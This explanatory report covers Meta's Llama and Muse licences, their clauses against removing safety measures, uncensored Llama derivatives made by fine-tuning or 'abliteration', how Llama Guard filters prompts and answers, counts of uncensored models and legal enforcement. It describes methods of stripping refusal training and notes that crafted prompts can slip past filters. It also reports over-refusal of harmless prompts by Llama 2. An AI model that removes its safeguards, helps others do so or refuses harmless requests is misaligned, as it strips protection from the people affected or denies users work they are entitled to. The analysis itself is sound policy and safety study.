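# Meta's Llama policies and the uncensored models built on Llama weights

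## What Meta's licence and use policy forbid

Meta makes Llama, a family of large language models. Most of Meta's American rivals keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them, but Meta has let people download Llama and run it on their own machines, subject to a licence and a list of forbidden uses. Some of these people have made and publicly shared versions that answer requests the original refuses. Whether Meta's terms forbid this depends on which release a person started from, because Meta writes new terms for each main release and has changed them on this point.

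### Weights, chat models and uncensored derivatives

The download is mostly the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. A fairly short program uses these numbers to predict what comes after a user's text. Anyone with the weights can run the model without asking Meta, and can also change the numbers. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever limits the licence puts on their use. "Open source" is a stricter term, and normally means that people may use the software for any purpose.

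The longest stage of Llama's training produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions of the same kind. Meta then trains the base model on examples of instructions and good responses to produce a chat model, whose file names usually include "Instruct". This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline some requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon. Meta has generally published both models.

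Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The result is a derivative, a model made by changing another model's weights. Most derivatives have ordinary purposes, such as making Llama better at Portuguese or tax law. An uncensored derivative is one changed so that it seldom or never refuses. Some makers fine-tune the chat model on examples in which it complies with every request. Others edit the weights directly to erase the internal pattern that leads to a refusal, a technique hobbyists call "abliteration". A maker can also start from the base model and train it to follow instructions without training it to refuse, and this method affects how one reads Meta's terms.

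Meta launched Llama in February 2023 (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). The original licence allowed only research use, and the weights leaked within weeks. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with terms that also allowed commercial use. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July, Llama 3.2 in September, Llama 3.3 in December, and Llama 4 in April 2025. It then mixed open and proprietary releases for a time, and returned to open weights in August 2026 under a new name, Muse.

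### The Community License, step by step

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" and anyone who uses or distributes "any portion or element" of the Llama Materials. That is Meta's term for the model, its weights, its code and its documentation. Most people who run a Llama derivative downloaded it from a stranger's page on Hugging Face, the largest site for publishing and downloading models, and have never seen Meta's acceptance screen. Under the licence's own terms, they still have a contract with Meta.

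Meta's Llama licence is free and worldwide, and it covers use, copying, distribution, modification and the making of derivative works. The grant itself does not limit how a modification may change the model's behaviour. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released a given Llama version must ask for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. This condition affects only a handful of firms.

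The maker of a derivative owns it, but that ownership is "subject to Meta's ownership of Llama Materials". Roughly speaking, a person who fine-tunes Llama owns the changes, while Meta still owns the underlying model and the licence still applies.

Anyone who passes on Llama or a derivative takes on several duties:

- They must supply a copy of the agreement and a short notice file naming Meta as copyright holder.
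- They must display the words "Built with Llama" somewhere prominent, such as the model's web page.
- If they have used Llama or its outputs to make or improve another model, they must put "Llama" at the beginning of that model's name.

The naming duty applies to uncensored derivatives too, so a publisher who complies with it must put Meta's brand at the front of the model's name.

Section 1.b.iv of the licence requires every use of the Llama Materials to comply with the law and with Meta's acceptable use policy, a separate document that sets out the forbidden uses. The section incorporates the policy "by reference", which makes it part of the licence without copying out its text. A breach of the policy is therefore a breach of the licence.

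If someone breaches the agreement, Meta "may terminate" it, so termination is not automatic. After termination, the person must delete the Llama Materials and stop using them. It is less clear whether they must also delete derivatives. The clauses on redistribution cover the Llama Materials "or any derivative works thereof", but the deletion clause covers only the Llama Materials, a term that includes Meta's own model and any portion of it. A fine-tuned model still consists largely of Meta's weights, some of them slightly altered, so Meta can reasonably argue that it contains such a portion. Users also accept all risks of using or redistributing the model, and they must indemnify Meta (cover its losses) if a third party brings a claim over what they did with it. How well these terms would hold up in court is a separate question. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*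 summarises a Reddit post saying that the Heretic project took down its Llama derivatives after a notice sent on Meta's behalf. If the post is accurate, the terms have had some effect outside court.

### What the acceptable use policy covers

Every version of the policy opens with the user agreeing not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for the listed purposes. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* sorts these purposes into four groups, which the later versions keep.

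The longest group of prohibitions concerns breaking the law or violating other people's rights. It covers terrorism, exploiting children, human trafficking, harassment, discrimination in jobs or credit, practising medicine or law without a licence, misusing personal data, and malware. Another group covers activities that risk death or injury, including military uses, illegal weapons, illegal drugs, operating critical infrastructure and encouraging self-harm. A group on deception covers fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as a person's work. The last group forbids only failing to tell end users about the known dangers of one's AI system.

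Some of these items forbid uses that are not crimes. For example, a power company would break the policy by using Llama 2 to help operate its grid, even if it did so carefully.

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the Llama 2 text almost word for word, and the Llama 3.1 policy likewise has no rule on removing safeguards. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* differs in several places.

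| Subject | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Forbids work that falls under US arms-export rules | Adds work that falls under the US statutes on biological and chemical weapons |
| Personal data | Forbids gathering or inferring sensitive data without the consents the law requires | Lists identity as well as health and demographic data, with an exception for people who have a legal right to the data |
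| Safety measures | No rule | Forbids action to circumvent or remove them |
| Outside tools | No rule | Forbids interacting with tools or models designed for unlawful content or harmful conduct, and presenting their output as Meta's or Llama's |
| European Union | No rule | Withholds the licence to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the EU, though not from end users of products containing them |

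Llama 4's licence, like Llama 3.2's, requires a derivative to carry the Llama name. But the policy's rule on outside tools forbids presenting a derivative's output as associated with Llama if its maker designed it to produce unlawful content, so nobody can publish such a model and comply with both requirements.

### The anti-circumvention clause

The change most directly relevant to uncensored derivatives came with Llama 3.2, when Meta's *Use Policy* added a ban on any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The Llama 4 policy has the same ban. In Llama 4's text, it extends to anyone who would "facilitate" such action, which could include someone who publishes a script for removing refusals without modifying a model themselves. It also covers enabling "functionality disabled by Meta". Because each release has its own policy, a developer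 working from Llama 3.3 needs to check the Llama 3.3 text rather than rely on the policy for 3.2 or 4.

Meta does not define "safety measures". The term surely covers refusal training, but it is less clear whether it covers Llama Guard, a separate Meta model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. A developer who runs Llama without installing Llama Guard has declined to add a safeguard, and it is hard to call that removal.

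The clause against removing safety measures is less clear than it first looks. In the Llama 4 policy, it comes last in the group of items about violating the law or others' rights. If that heading governs every item, users promise only not to break the law or violate someone's rights by removing safety measures. Changing numbers in a file on one's own computer would not ordinarily do either. But other items in the group don't fit this narrow reading well. The item on personal data makes an exception for people who have a legal right to the data, which would be pointless if the heading already limited the list to unlawful acts. The item on discrimination covers "unlawful or harmful conduct". Meta more probably meant the heading as a loose label and each item as a separate ban.

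The other difficulty is the word "use". The policy lists things that people may not use Llama *to* do. Read literally, a ban on using Llama to remove safety measures covers someone who asks the model for help in defeating a safeguard, perhaps in another system, but does not obviously cover someone who alters Llama itself. The licence gives this reading some support because it lists "use" and making modifications as separate rights.

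However, the phrase about functionality "disabled by Meta" makes little sense unless the clause concerns Meta's own products. Fine-tuning a model, or looking for the internal pattern behind its refusals, also requires running it repeatedly, which is use by any ordinary standard. The broad reading, that the clause forbids removing the refusals from Llama, is the better one, though a lawyer for the maker of an uncensored model could still argue against it.

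Even on the broad reading, the clause covers only intentional acts, so a developer who fine-tunes Llama on tax law and finds that it now refuses less often has not broken it. The clause also requires something to circumvent or remove, and the base model has had no refusal training. Someone who trains the base model to follow instructions without also training it to refuse has arguably removed nothing, though the result is much the same as a chat model with its refusal training stripped out.

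### One derivative under three sets of terms

Suppose a hobbyist removes the refusals from three Meta chat models and publishes the results on Hugging Face, each with a page saying the model will answer anything. The original models are Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Muse Glimmer, the smaller of Meta's two open-weight releases of 2026.

The Llama 3.1 licence lets a hobbyist modify the model and own the result, and the use policy does not forbid removing refusals as such. The hobbyist must pass on the agreement, attach the notice, follow the naming rule and tell users about known dangers. A model page that advertises the missing refusals comes closer to meeting this duty to warn than one that does not mention them.

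The remaining promise is not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes. Hugging Face users argued over this promise in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread about an uncensored derivative of Llama 3, whose policy contains the same words. One argued that if the modification worked as advertised, the model violated the policy by letting other people use Llama 3 for crime. Another replied that the derivative had the same licence and policy as the original, which still prohibited those uses even if the derivative made them easier.

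The disagreement is over the meaning of "allow". If it means "make possible", then anyone who republishes Llama unaltered is also in breach, because the original can help with some crimes too, but the licence plainly permits republication. If it means "give permission", the hobbyist can comply just by attaching Meta's terms, and the promise places almost no limit on people who make derivatives. A reading between these two seems to fit the text best. Many items in the policy forbid promoting or facilitating a harm as well as committing it, so a hobbyist who advertises the model as a tool for writing malware has broken the policy, while one who offers it for fiction, or for no stated purpose, probably has not.

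All of this still applies to Llama 3.2, whose policy adds the anti-circumvention clause. On the broad reading of that clause, the hobbyist breaches the policy by erasing the refusals, even if they never publish the model. Meta would not need to show that somebody had used the model for a crime, or settle what "allow" means. If a court preferred one of the narrow readings, the hobbyist would be in the same position as the Llama 3.1 maker. The clause would also be much harder to apply if the hobbyist had started from the base model.

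Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, came out in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. People may modify and redistribute the work for any purpose if they include the licence text, mark the files they have changed and keep existing notices. The copyright permission is irrevocable while they meet those conditions, so Meta cannot withdraw it because it dislikes what a derivative does. The hobbyist may remove the refusals and publish the result without using Meta's brand. Featherless' *Muse Glimmer 30B uncensored* (2026), a listing on a model-hosting site, shows one such derivative, under Apache 2.0 and dated 11 August. The programmer Simon Willison had welcomed the original model's "clean" licence a day earlier in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026).

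### The Muse terms of 2026

Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, but *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card documenting the release, also points readers to a "Usage Policy". A copy of the card in Interfaze's *Muse Glimmer 30B* shows that the link leads to a separate file in Meta's Hugging Face repository. Accounts of the release describe the terms differently. *Meta Reopens Its Models*, a note by the technology analysts Futurum Group, says Meta dropped the acceptable use annex when it moved from Llama's licence to Apache 2.0. The hosting company Baseten says Glimmer is open to commercial use, modification and redistribution "subject to its terms and usage policy".

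Both descriptions can be true, because a policy can exist without being part of the licence. Llama's licence makes the acceptable use policy binding, but nothing in Apache 2.0 could do the same for an outside document. The link to Glimmer's policy also appears among recommendations that developers run their own safety tests and add guardrails. Elsewhere in the card, Meta describes only illegal uses and uses prohibited by Apache 2.0 as out of scope, and Apache 2.0 prohibits none. The usage policy could bind the hobbyist only by some other means, such as an acceptance screen before the download. Amanda Brock, who heads the open-technology body OpenUK, read the release much as Willison did. Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes Brock as calling Apache 2.0 "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions", while noting that Meta had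 kept back the training data and code.

Meta licensed its larger model, Muse Spark Open, differently. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced the 816-billion-weight model on 15 October under a new "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms", but does not spell out those terms. Lambert (2026) summarises the licence in a newsletter article, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept an acceptable use policy. These conditions also apply to the model's outputs and derivatives.

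A company that deploys the model needs a separate agreement with Meta if its revenue exceeds $20 million a month. According to Lambert, this includes revenue from the company's entire business, not only from the model. Many mid-sized firms make that much, $240 million a year, whereas Llama's threshold of 700 million monthly users applied to almost no companies.

For a hobbyist, an uncensored Muse Spark Open differs from an uncensored Glimmer because the uses forbidden for the original model are also forbidden for the derivative, as with Llama. Removing the refusals is itself a breach only if the Muse policy repeats the clause that Meta introduced with Llama 3.2. Lambert's summary lists no such ban, but it has only four points and is mainly about commercial use, so the omission is weak evidence.

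The two sets of terms may differ because the models differ in capability. In the Glimmer card, Meta says the model falls outside its definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, and judges it unlikely to enable new threats. Futurum Group explains the choice of Apache 2.0 on commercial grounds, arguing that hardware makers and software firms will not build a product on a licence with conditions attached, and that Meta gives up little revenue by publishing a model of that size.

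## Meta's technical safeguards and who controls them

Meta's licences set out what people may do with a model but do not affect what it will write. To control its output, Meta relies on refusal training, a separate filter model called Llama Guard, and written advice to developers. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training. Llama Guard runs only if whoever operates the model installs it, and developers do not have to follow the advice.

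### Refusal training

Refusal training adjusts the same weights that produce the chat model's other answers, rather than adding a separate file or setting. The safeguard therefore comes with each download and works on a laptop with no internet connection. Users do not have to install it or know it exists.

Researchers showed in 2023 that they could undo Llama 2's refusal training for under $200 while keeping the model's general ability.

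Someone who builds an uncensored model from a base model has no refusals to remove. Meta publishes base models for ordinary reasons. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* recommends them for general language applications and the chat models for dialogue. A firm that wants to sort insurance claims, for example, does not need a model trained to chat.

### Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a language model that developers run alongside a chat model to check users' requests and the chat model's answers. Meta released the first version in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue that existing moderation tools were poorly suited to this job because they did not distinguish between a user asking for something harmful and an AI providing it, had fixed rules, and were available only through their owners' servers. Developers can download Llama Guard's weights, as they can Llama's.

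For each check, the developer's software sends Llama Guard a block of text containing an instruction to judge either the user or the AI, a numbered list of hazard categories, the conversation, and the format for the result. When the software checks a prompt, it must leave out the chat model's answer. When it checks an answer, it includes the prompt for context, as Meta explains in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Llama Guard only returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates, so the developer has to write the code that blocks a message.

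The first version of Llama Guard had six categories. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, has fourteen, and most of the new ones cover subjects that were not in the first list.

| First version (2023) | Nearest categories in Llama Guard 4 (2025) |
|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Violent crimes; hate |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation |
| Guns and illegal weapons | Indiscriminate weapons; non-violent crimes (which include making unlicensed firearms) |
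| Regulated or controlled substances | Non-violent crimes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Criminal planning | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes |
| No equivalent | Defamation; specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property; elections; code interpreter abuse |

Developers can reword these categories, add their own or leave some out. Inan and colleagues trained the first version to follow whatever list it receives. In some training examples, they deleted the category that a text violated and relabelled the text "safe". A developer who drops the weapons category should therefore expect Llama Guard to pass text about weapons. Many products could not use the filter without this flexibility. The default list in Llama Guard 4 covers erotica and specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so it would repeatedly flag a tax adviser's chatbot.

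To make the training data, Meta's team took opening prompts from a dataset by Anthropic, a rival AI company, and generated replies with an internal Llama model, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, staff who look for ways to make models misbehave, then labelled each prompt and reply. The team fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model on three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs and kept the rest for testing. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

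Inan and colleagues scored the filters by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a filter catches unsafe text without flagging safe text. A perfect score is 1. On their own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for answers, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.764 and 0.769. But that test used Llama Guard's own categories and drew on the same pool of examples as its training data. On a dataset built by OpenAI around its own categories, OpenAI's tool scored slightly higher, 0.856 to 0.847. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that neither company had trained on, both scored much lower, with Llama Guard ahead 0.626 to 0.588. ToxicChat is probably the better guide to how the filter would perform in a new product.

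Later versions took their hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry group that writes standard tests for AI. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reprints the results of Meta's internal tests, in which the Llama Guard 3 filter did better than its predecessor and GPT-4, with far fewer false alarms. For Llama Guard 4, Meta cut down one of its Llama 4 models to 12 billion weights and trained it to judge images together with text. Meta reused the training data from version 3. It also added multilingual text and examples with several images, according to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of the model card published by the hosting company DeepInfra.

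The chip maker NVIDIA also hosts a copy of the card, which includes Meta's accuracy figures. On Meta's English test of chat-model answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones, slightly better than version 3 on both counts. On Meta's test in seven other languages, it caught 43% of the unsafe answers. Meta warns that carefully written prompts may defeat the filter, and that judging defamation or election claims can require current facts that the model lacks.

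### The advice to developers

In the Responsible Use Guide it published with Llama 2, Meta recommends that developers filter everything that goes into the model and everything that comes out. It also tells them to look for risks in each layer of a product, test for abuse, and give users a way to report bad answers, with a team ready to act on the reports.

The American think tank New America, in *Responsible Use* (2023), found the guide sensible but vague. It mainly complained that Meta placed "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers" and gave them too little specific help. It wanted worked examples and more than one paragraph on defining a product's purpose. A chatbot that answers only questions about colleges can reject everything else, so its developer has far fewer kinds of abuse to consider than the developer of a general assistant.

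In its FAQ, Meta now points Llama developers to a successor, the Developer Use Guide.

### One request on two computers

Suppose a homework app runs Llama 4 and filters both prompts and answers. When a user asks how to make a bomb, the app sends the question to Llama Guard 4 before the chat model receives it. Meta's model card uses the same question as its example, and there the filter returns "unsafe" and the code for indiscriminate weapons. The app's code reads the label and shows the user an error message.

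A disguised version of the question might get past this check and reach the chat model, which will probably decline because of its refusal training. The app sends the question and the refusal to Llama Guard, which should label the refusal safe, and the user sees it. If the chat model complies instead, Llama Guard has another chance to catch the problem, now with the dangerous text itself to check. If that fails too, another user may report the answer, and the company can close the account.

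A developer who finds this too strict can drop one of the checks. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts prevented more violations than filtering answers but also led to more refusals overall. Filtering only answers gives the chat model a chance to respond safely to an awkward question.

If the same person downloads the chat model to a private computer and types the same question, refusal training is the only safeguard unless the owner installs a filter. An uncensored derivative lacks that training's protection too, and will probably answer as well as it can. Nobody else sees the exchange. Meta says it cannot view prompts to downloaded models or their responses unless users publish them or give them to Meta. It therefore has no account to suspend and no way to count such requests.

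The filter is independent of the model's refusals, which also helps careful developers. A publisher could use an uncensored Llama derivative to write crime fiction and still block answers about chemical weapons with Llama Guard, though running the filter would be the publisher's choice.

### How many uncensored derivatives exist

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count. The AI security company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which other people had mostly made so the models would run on ordinary computers. It also found 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets, for a total of 12,360 repositories (each one a project's page and files).

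10a Labs traced 57% of the modified models to Western companies, and Llama accounted for 52% of the Western models whose origin it could identify. This suggests that roughly 30% of the whole collection descends from Llama, more than from any other Western family. But the Chinese share of new uncensored repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed around or a little below half. The count begins in 2024, so it misses the uncensored derivatives of the first Llama and Llama 2 that people published in 2023.

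Makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the work came into use. After that, they published about 338 a month.

These numbers are approximate. 10a Labs had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the search results in a single pass and did not check a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. It counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and it did not search other model hubs or private collections.

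Two other studies give totals of the same order of magnitude. According to 10a Labs, Sokhansanj's 2025 preprint *Uncensored AI in the Wild* covers 8,608 uncensored models on Hugging Face and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so the label "uncensored" does not guarantee an answer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identified about 11,000 by training a classifier on a small set of known examples. The three collections surely overlap, so adding their totals would count some models more than once.

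The number of people who use these models is much less clear. 10a Labs gives no download totals, and a download count would miss people who copy a file from a friend or use the model through someone else's website. The company found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use or recommend an uncensored model. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This suggests growing use by developers, but the projects draw on all model families, not only Llama.

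### Why people make and use them

Eric Hartford, who makes the popular Dolphin family of uncensored models, gave his reasons in a 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*. He argued that the refusals in mainstream models reflect American values many users do not share and get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with an evil character. He also thought that a model running on his own computer should do what he asks. His more technical argument was that people who want different limits need a model without any, so that they can add their own.

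Llama 2's behavior partly supported this complaint. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions worded to resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a running Python process. Llama 2's chat model refused more than a third of them outright. The test is deliberately hard, so the figure does not mean that Llama 2 refused a third of ordinary requests. But a programmer who had met a few such refusals had a reason unrelated to weapons or crime to look for another version.

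When Meta released Llama 3, it said that changes to the later stages of training had substantially reduced false refusals. It also tested Llama Guard 3 on XSTest and reported fewer false alarms, according to Microsoft's copy of the results.

The number of new uncensored models has risen since then, though automation explains part of the increase. Demand might have fallen if false refusals were the main reason for uncensoring models, so other motives probably matter more now. The GitHub projects give some idea of these motives. 10a Labs classed 37% of the projects as general chatbots, 16% as cybersecurity tools and 16% as tools for processing documents. Another 92 projects were for erotic role-play or stories, which are legal in many places but which Llama Guard's default categories would flag. There is also commercial demand. The company Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a model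 by the French firm Mistral and sells access to it.

10a Labs judged a quarter of the projects to be explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It called the other three quarters ambiguous because people could use them for good or ill. For example, a security tester and a criminal hacker may want the same program. The figures describe what developers published, not what users did with it. An AI model again did the sorting, and nobody had checked its results against human judgement.

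### The safety training of Muse Spark Open

Meta tried to make the model itself harder to misuse when it released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. It had offered Muse Spark since August on its own servers, where it could put filters around the model. Meta's PyTorch team writes in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the open-weight version received extra safety training to make it more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails".

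In a model card passage that Lambert quotes, Meta still advises developers to add guardrails suited to their product. But Meta cannot make anyone add them, so it has reason to prepare for people who will not. Lambert thinks the open model is Muse Spark 1.2 with this training added, and that the training lowered its score on a widely used index of model ability by only about one point.

"Standalone" refers to the model as Meta released it, when a user types a hostile prompt and no filter is running. Neither Meta's announcement nor the PyTorch article gives evidence that the training would survive a change to the weights. Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met its thresholds for release, but neither text mentions a test on a copy modified to comply. Meta may have run such a test, since it refers readers to the model card for detailed results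 and promised a full evaluation report. The PyTorch article also announces tools for fine-tuning the model on the day of release.

The answer could matter a lot for a model this capable. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a related model that Meta offers only through its own chat service. When Meta tested that model without safeguards, it could not rule out "high risk" in the chemical and biological domain. With safeguards in place, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. That lower rating depended on safeguards that users could not remove. The ratings do not carry over to Muse Spark Open, a different version with different training.

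Muse Spark Open's size gives it some protection against modification for now. It has 816 billion weights, and Meta's suggested setup for running it at home uses two high-end Apple desktop computers. Modifying a model generally takes more hardware than running it. By contrast, 41% of the uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough for a laptop. Few hobbyists can afford to retrain Muse Spark Open, but if one well-equipped group publishes a retrained version, everyone else can download it.

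## How the terms can be enforced against a derivative

Once an uncensored derivative is public, Meta can only sue its maker or ask the sites hosting it to remove the file. The hobbyist who removed the refusals from Llama 3.2 and published the result on Hugging Face is a fairly favourable test case for Meta, because the better reading of that version's use policy forbids this. Even so, a complaint about the model has to get through several stages and can fail at any of them.

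### From a model page to a named person

Before Meta can enforce its terms, someone has to notice the model. Meta cannot see private use, so it depends on public pages, news reports and tips. Its Llama policies give an email address for reporting violations. The hobbyist advertises the missing refusals on the model's page, so anyone who searches for uncensored models can find it. They will also find thousands of others, and Meta has to decide which are worth pursuing.

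Showing that the model descends from Llama is usually the easy part. Makers tend to name the original model so that users know what they are downloading. If the hobbyist hid the origin, Meta could compare the two sets of weights. Erasing refusals changes the weights only slightly, so they would still closely match Llama's, unlike those of a model trained from scratch. Blending several models makes the comparison harder. A model trained only on Llama's answers shares no weights with it, so Meta would need other evidence.

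The account of a derivative's maker may show only a nickname. Meta asks people for their names before they download Llama from its official pages, but it may not be able to match those records to a Hugging Face account. People can also give false details or get the model elsewhere. US law lets a copyright owner seek a subpoena for a host's account records without first filing a lawsuit. For a contract claim, Meta would generally have to sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order disclosure. Either route might produce only a throwaway email address.

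### Whether Meta owns the weights

Copyright would be Meta's strongest claim because it applies to everyone, including people who never saw the licence. Open-source licences usually depend on it. The owner permits copying on conditions, and someone who breaks them loses the permission and infringes the copyright. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that this mechanism probably fails for AI models because nobody owns a copyright in the weights.

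Henderson and Lemley's main argument against copyright in model weights is that they may lack a human author. US copyright protects works by human authors, and the Copyright Office looks for a person who had creative control over the work and formed its expression. Meta's engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the individual weights. The Office compares someone who prompts an AI image generator to a client giving instructions to an artist, and Henderson and Lemley think training a model may be even further removed from authorship. They also argue that weights are functional. Copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning input into output.

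Meta could reply that courts protect compiled software, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. People who download Llama also copy the whole file, not just a functional part of it. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software translates code a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. This is a good answer, but a court might still find enough human choice in the selection of the data and the design of the training.

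Meta probably owns the copyright in the code it supplies for running Llama, but users can run the weights with other software. Meta could also argue that the model stores copies of material it owns. That would be awkward, because authors who sue AI companies over training data make much the same argument about their own books. According to a Business Insider report summarised in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, Meta used copyright to protect Llama while arguing against other people's copyright claims.

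Two other US statutes probably do not help Meta enforce its terms. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking some technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office has said that getting around a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under that law. The main federal law against hacking covers access to a computer, or part of one, that a person has no right to enter, but as Henderson and Lemley point out, Meta has already given the user the entire model.

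### Whether a contract binds the person with the file

Meta can bring a contract claim without owning a copyright, but only against someone who agreed to its terms. A hobbyist who downloaded Llama 3.2 from Meta's official page and clicked "I Accept" probably has a contract with Meta, since US courts generally enforce such agreements.

People who download the derivative may not be bound by the licence, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A licence file in the download folder may give them notice of the terms without showing that they accepted them. Henderson and Lemley also report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, though they give no count. A hobbyist who started from such a copy may never have agreed to anything. Meta also cannot easily blame the first person for passing the model on, because its licence allows redistribution.

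Meta has already lost one case on a similar point. It sued Bright Data, which collects public data from Facebook and Instagram, for breaking Meta's terms of use. In January 2024 a federal court in California rejected the claim because Bright Data could collect the data without logging in to an account covered by those terms.

Federal copyright law can prevent a company from enforcing even a valid contract. It overrides some state-law claims that are effectively copyright claims, including claims over material that copyright does not protect. US appeals courts disagree about how this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary two-party contract differs enough from copyright to remain enforceable. In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken the site's terms by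 copying its transcriptions, because the court thought Genius was really trying to control copying.

Llama's licence sends disputes to California, where the law is less settled. In 2024 a federal judge there, William Alsup, ruled that the social network X could not use its terms to stop Bright Data from collecting and selling public posts, writing that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system".

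Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful use to be more enforceable than bans on competition, because a rule against writing malware, for example, is more about public safety than copying. The clause against removing safety measures is harder to classify. Its purpose is safety, but it limits how people may modify the model, and copyright gives owners control over modified versions. A court that followed the New York decision might therefore enforce Llama's ban on malware but not the clause against removing safety measures, which matters most for uncensored derivatives.

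### What Meta could win

If Meta got past these objections, it would still have to show what it had lost through the breach. It gives Llama away, so an uncensored copy would lose it few sales, and damage to its reputation is hard to value. People harmed by a user of the model could lose far more, but those losses are not Meta's. Meta would have its clearest claim for damages if a victim successfully sued it, since the licence makes users cover such claims, though a hobbyist might not have the money. Copyright would help here too, because a US court can award statutory damages for infringement without proof of loss if the owner registered the work in time.

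A court order to take the model down would probably be worth more to Meta than damages, but it would not bind third parties who already had copies. Meta also has reasons not to sue. Henderson and Lemley note that AI companies that train on other people's web pages make unsympathetic plaintiffs, and that a defeat could weaken terms of use more widely. Meta relies on similar terms to keep data collectors off its social networks.

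### What a hub can do

A takedown notice costs much less than a lawsuit. The DMCA protects websites from liability for their users' copyright infringement if, among other things, they remove material after a valid complaint. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* asks for complaints to be as specific as possible. The uploader can respond with a counter notice, and GitHub lists as one possible ground that the complainant "does not hold the copyright". Under the DMCA, the host then restores the file 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter notice, unless the complainant goes to court. An uploader could therefore force Meta to either drop the complaint or ask a court to decide whether it holds copyright in the weights.

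A hub can also remove a model under its own rules, without deciding who owns it. Hugging Face did this in 2022, when it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board. But it still hosts thousands of uncensored models, so it evidently does not remove models just for lacking refusals. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) cites research showing that Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce their own policies across thousands of models, each of which may have its own restrictions.

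Removing the hobbyist's page stops new downloads from that page only. Meta would have to separately pursue compressed copies on other people's accounts. It also cannot check whether anyone has deleted Llama after termination, as the licence requires.

### Meta's enforcement record

After the first Llama leaked, Meta filed takedown requests against copies that people had put on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta had offered the model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and a download link appeared on the message board 4chan a week later. In a request dated 20 March, Meta told GitHub that it owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in the material (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to a whole network of 403 repositories.

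The model kept spreading, people began to contest the notices, and Meta eventually gave up. In June two US senators complained that the model was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

Those notices were about leaked copies, not missing refusals. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. The closest Meta is known to have come to enforcing its terms against an uncensored derivative is its notice to Heretic, a free project that automates the removal of refusals. Techyon's second-hand account of the project's retreat is thin evidence, but it suggests that a letter can be enough to make a public project back down. Other people can still use the tool on their own copies of Llama.

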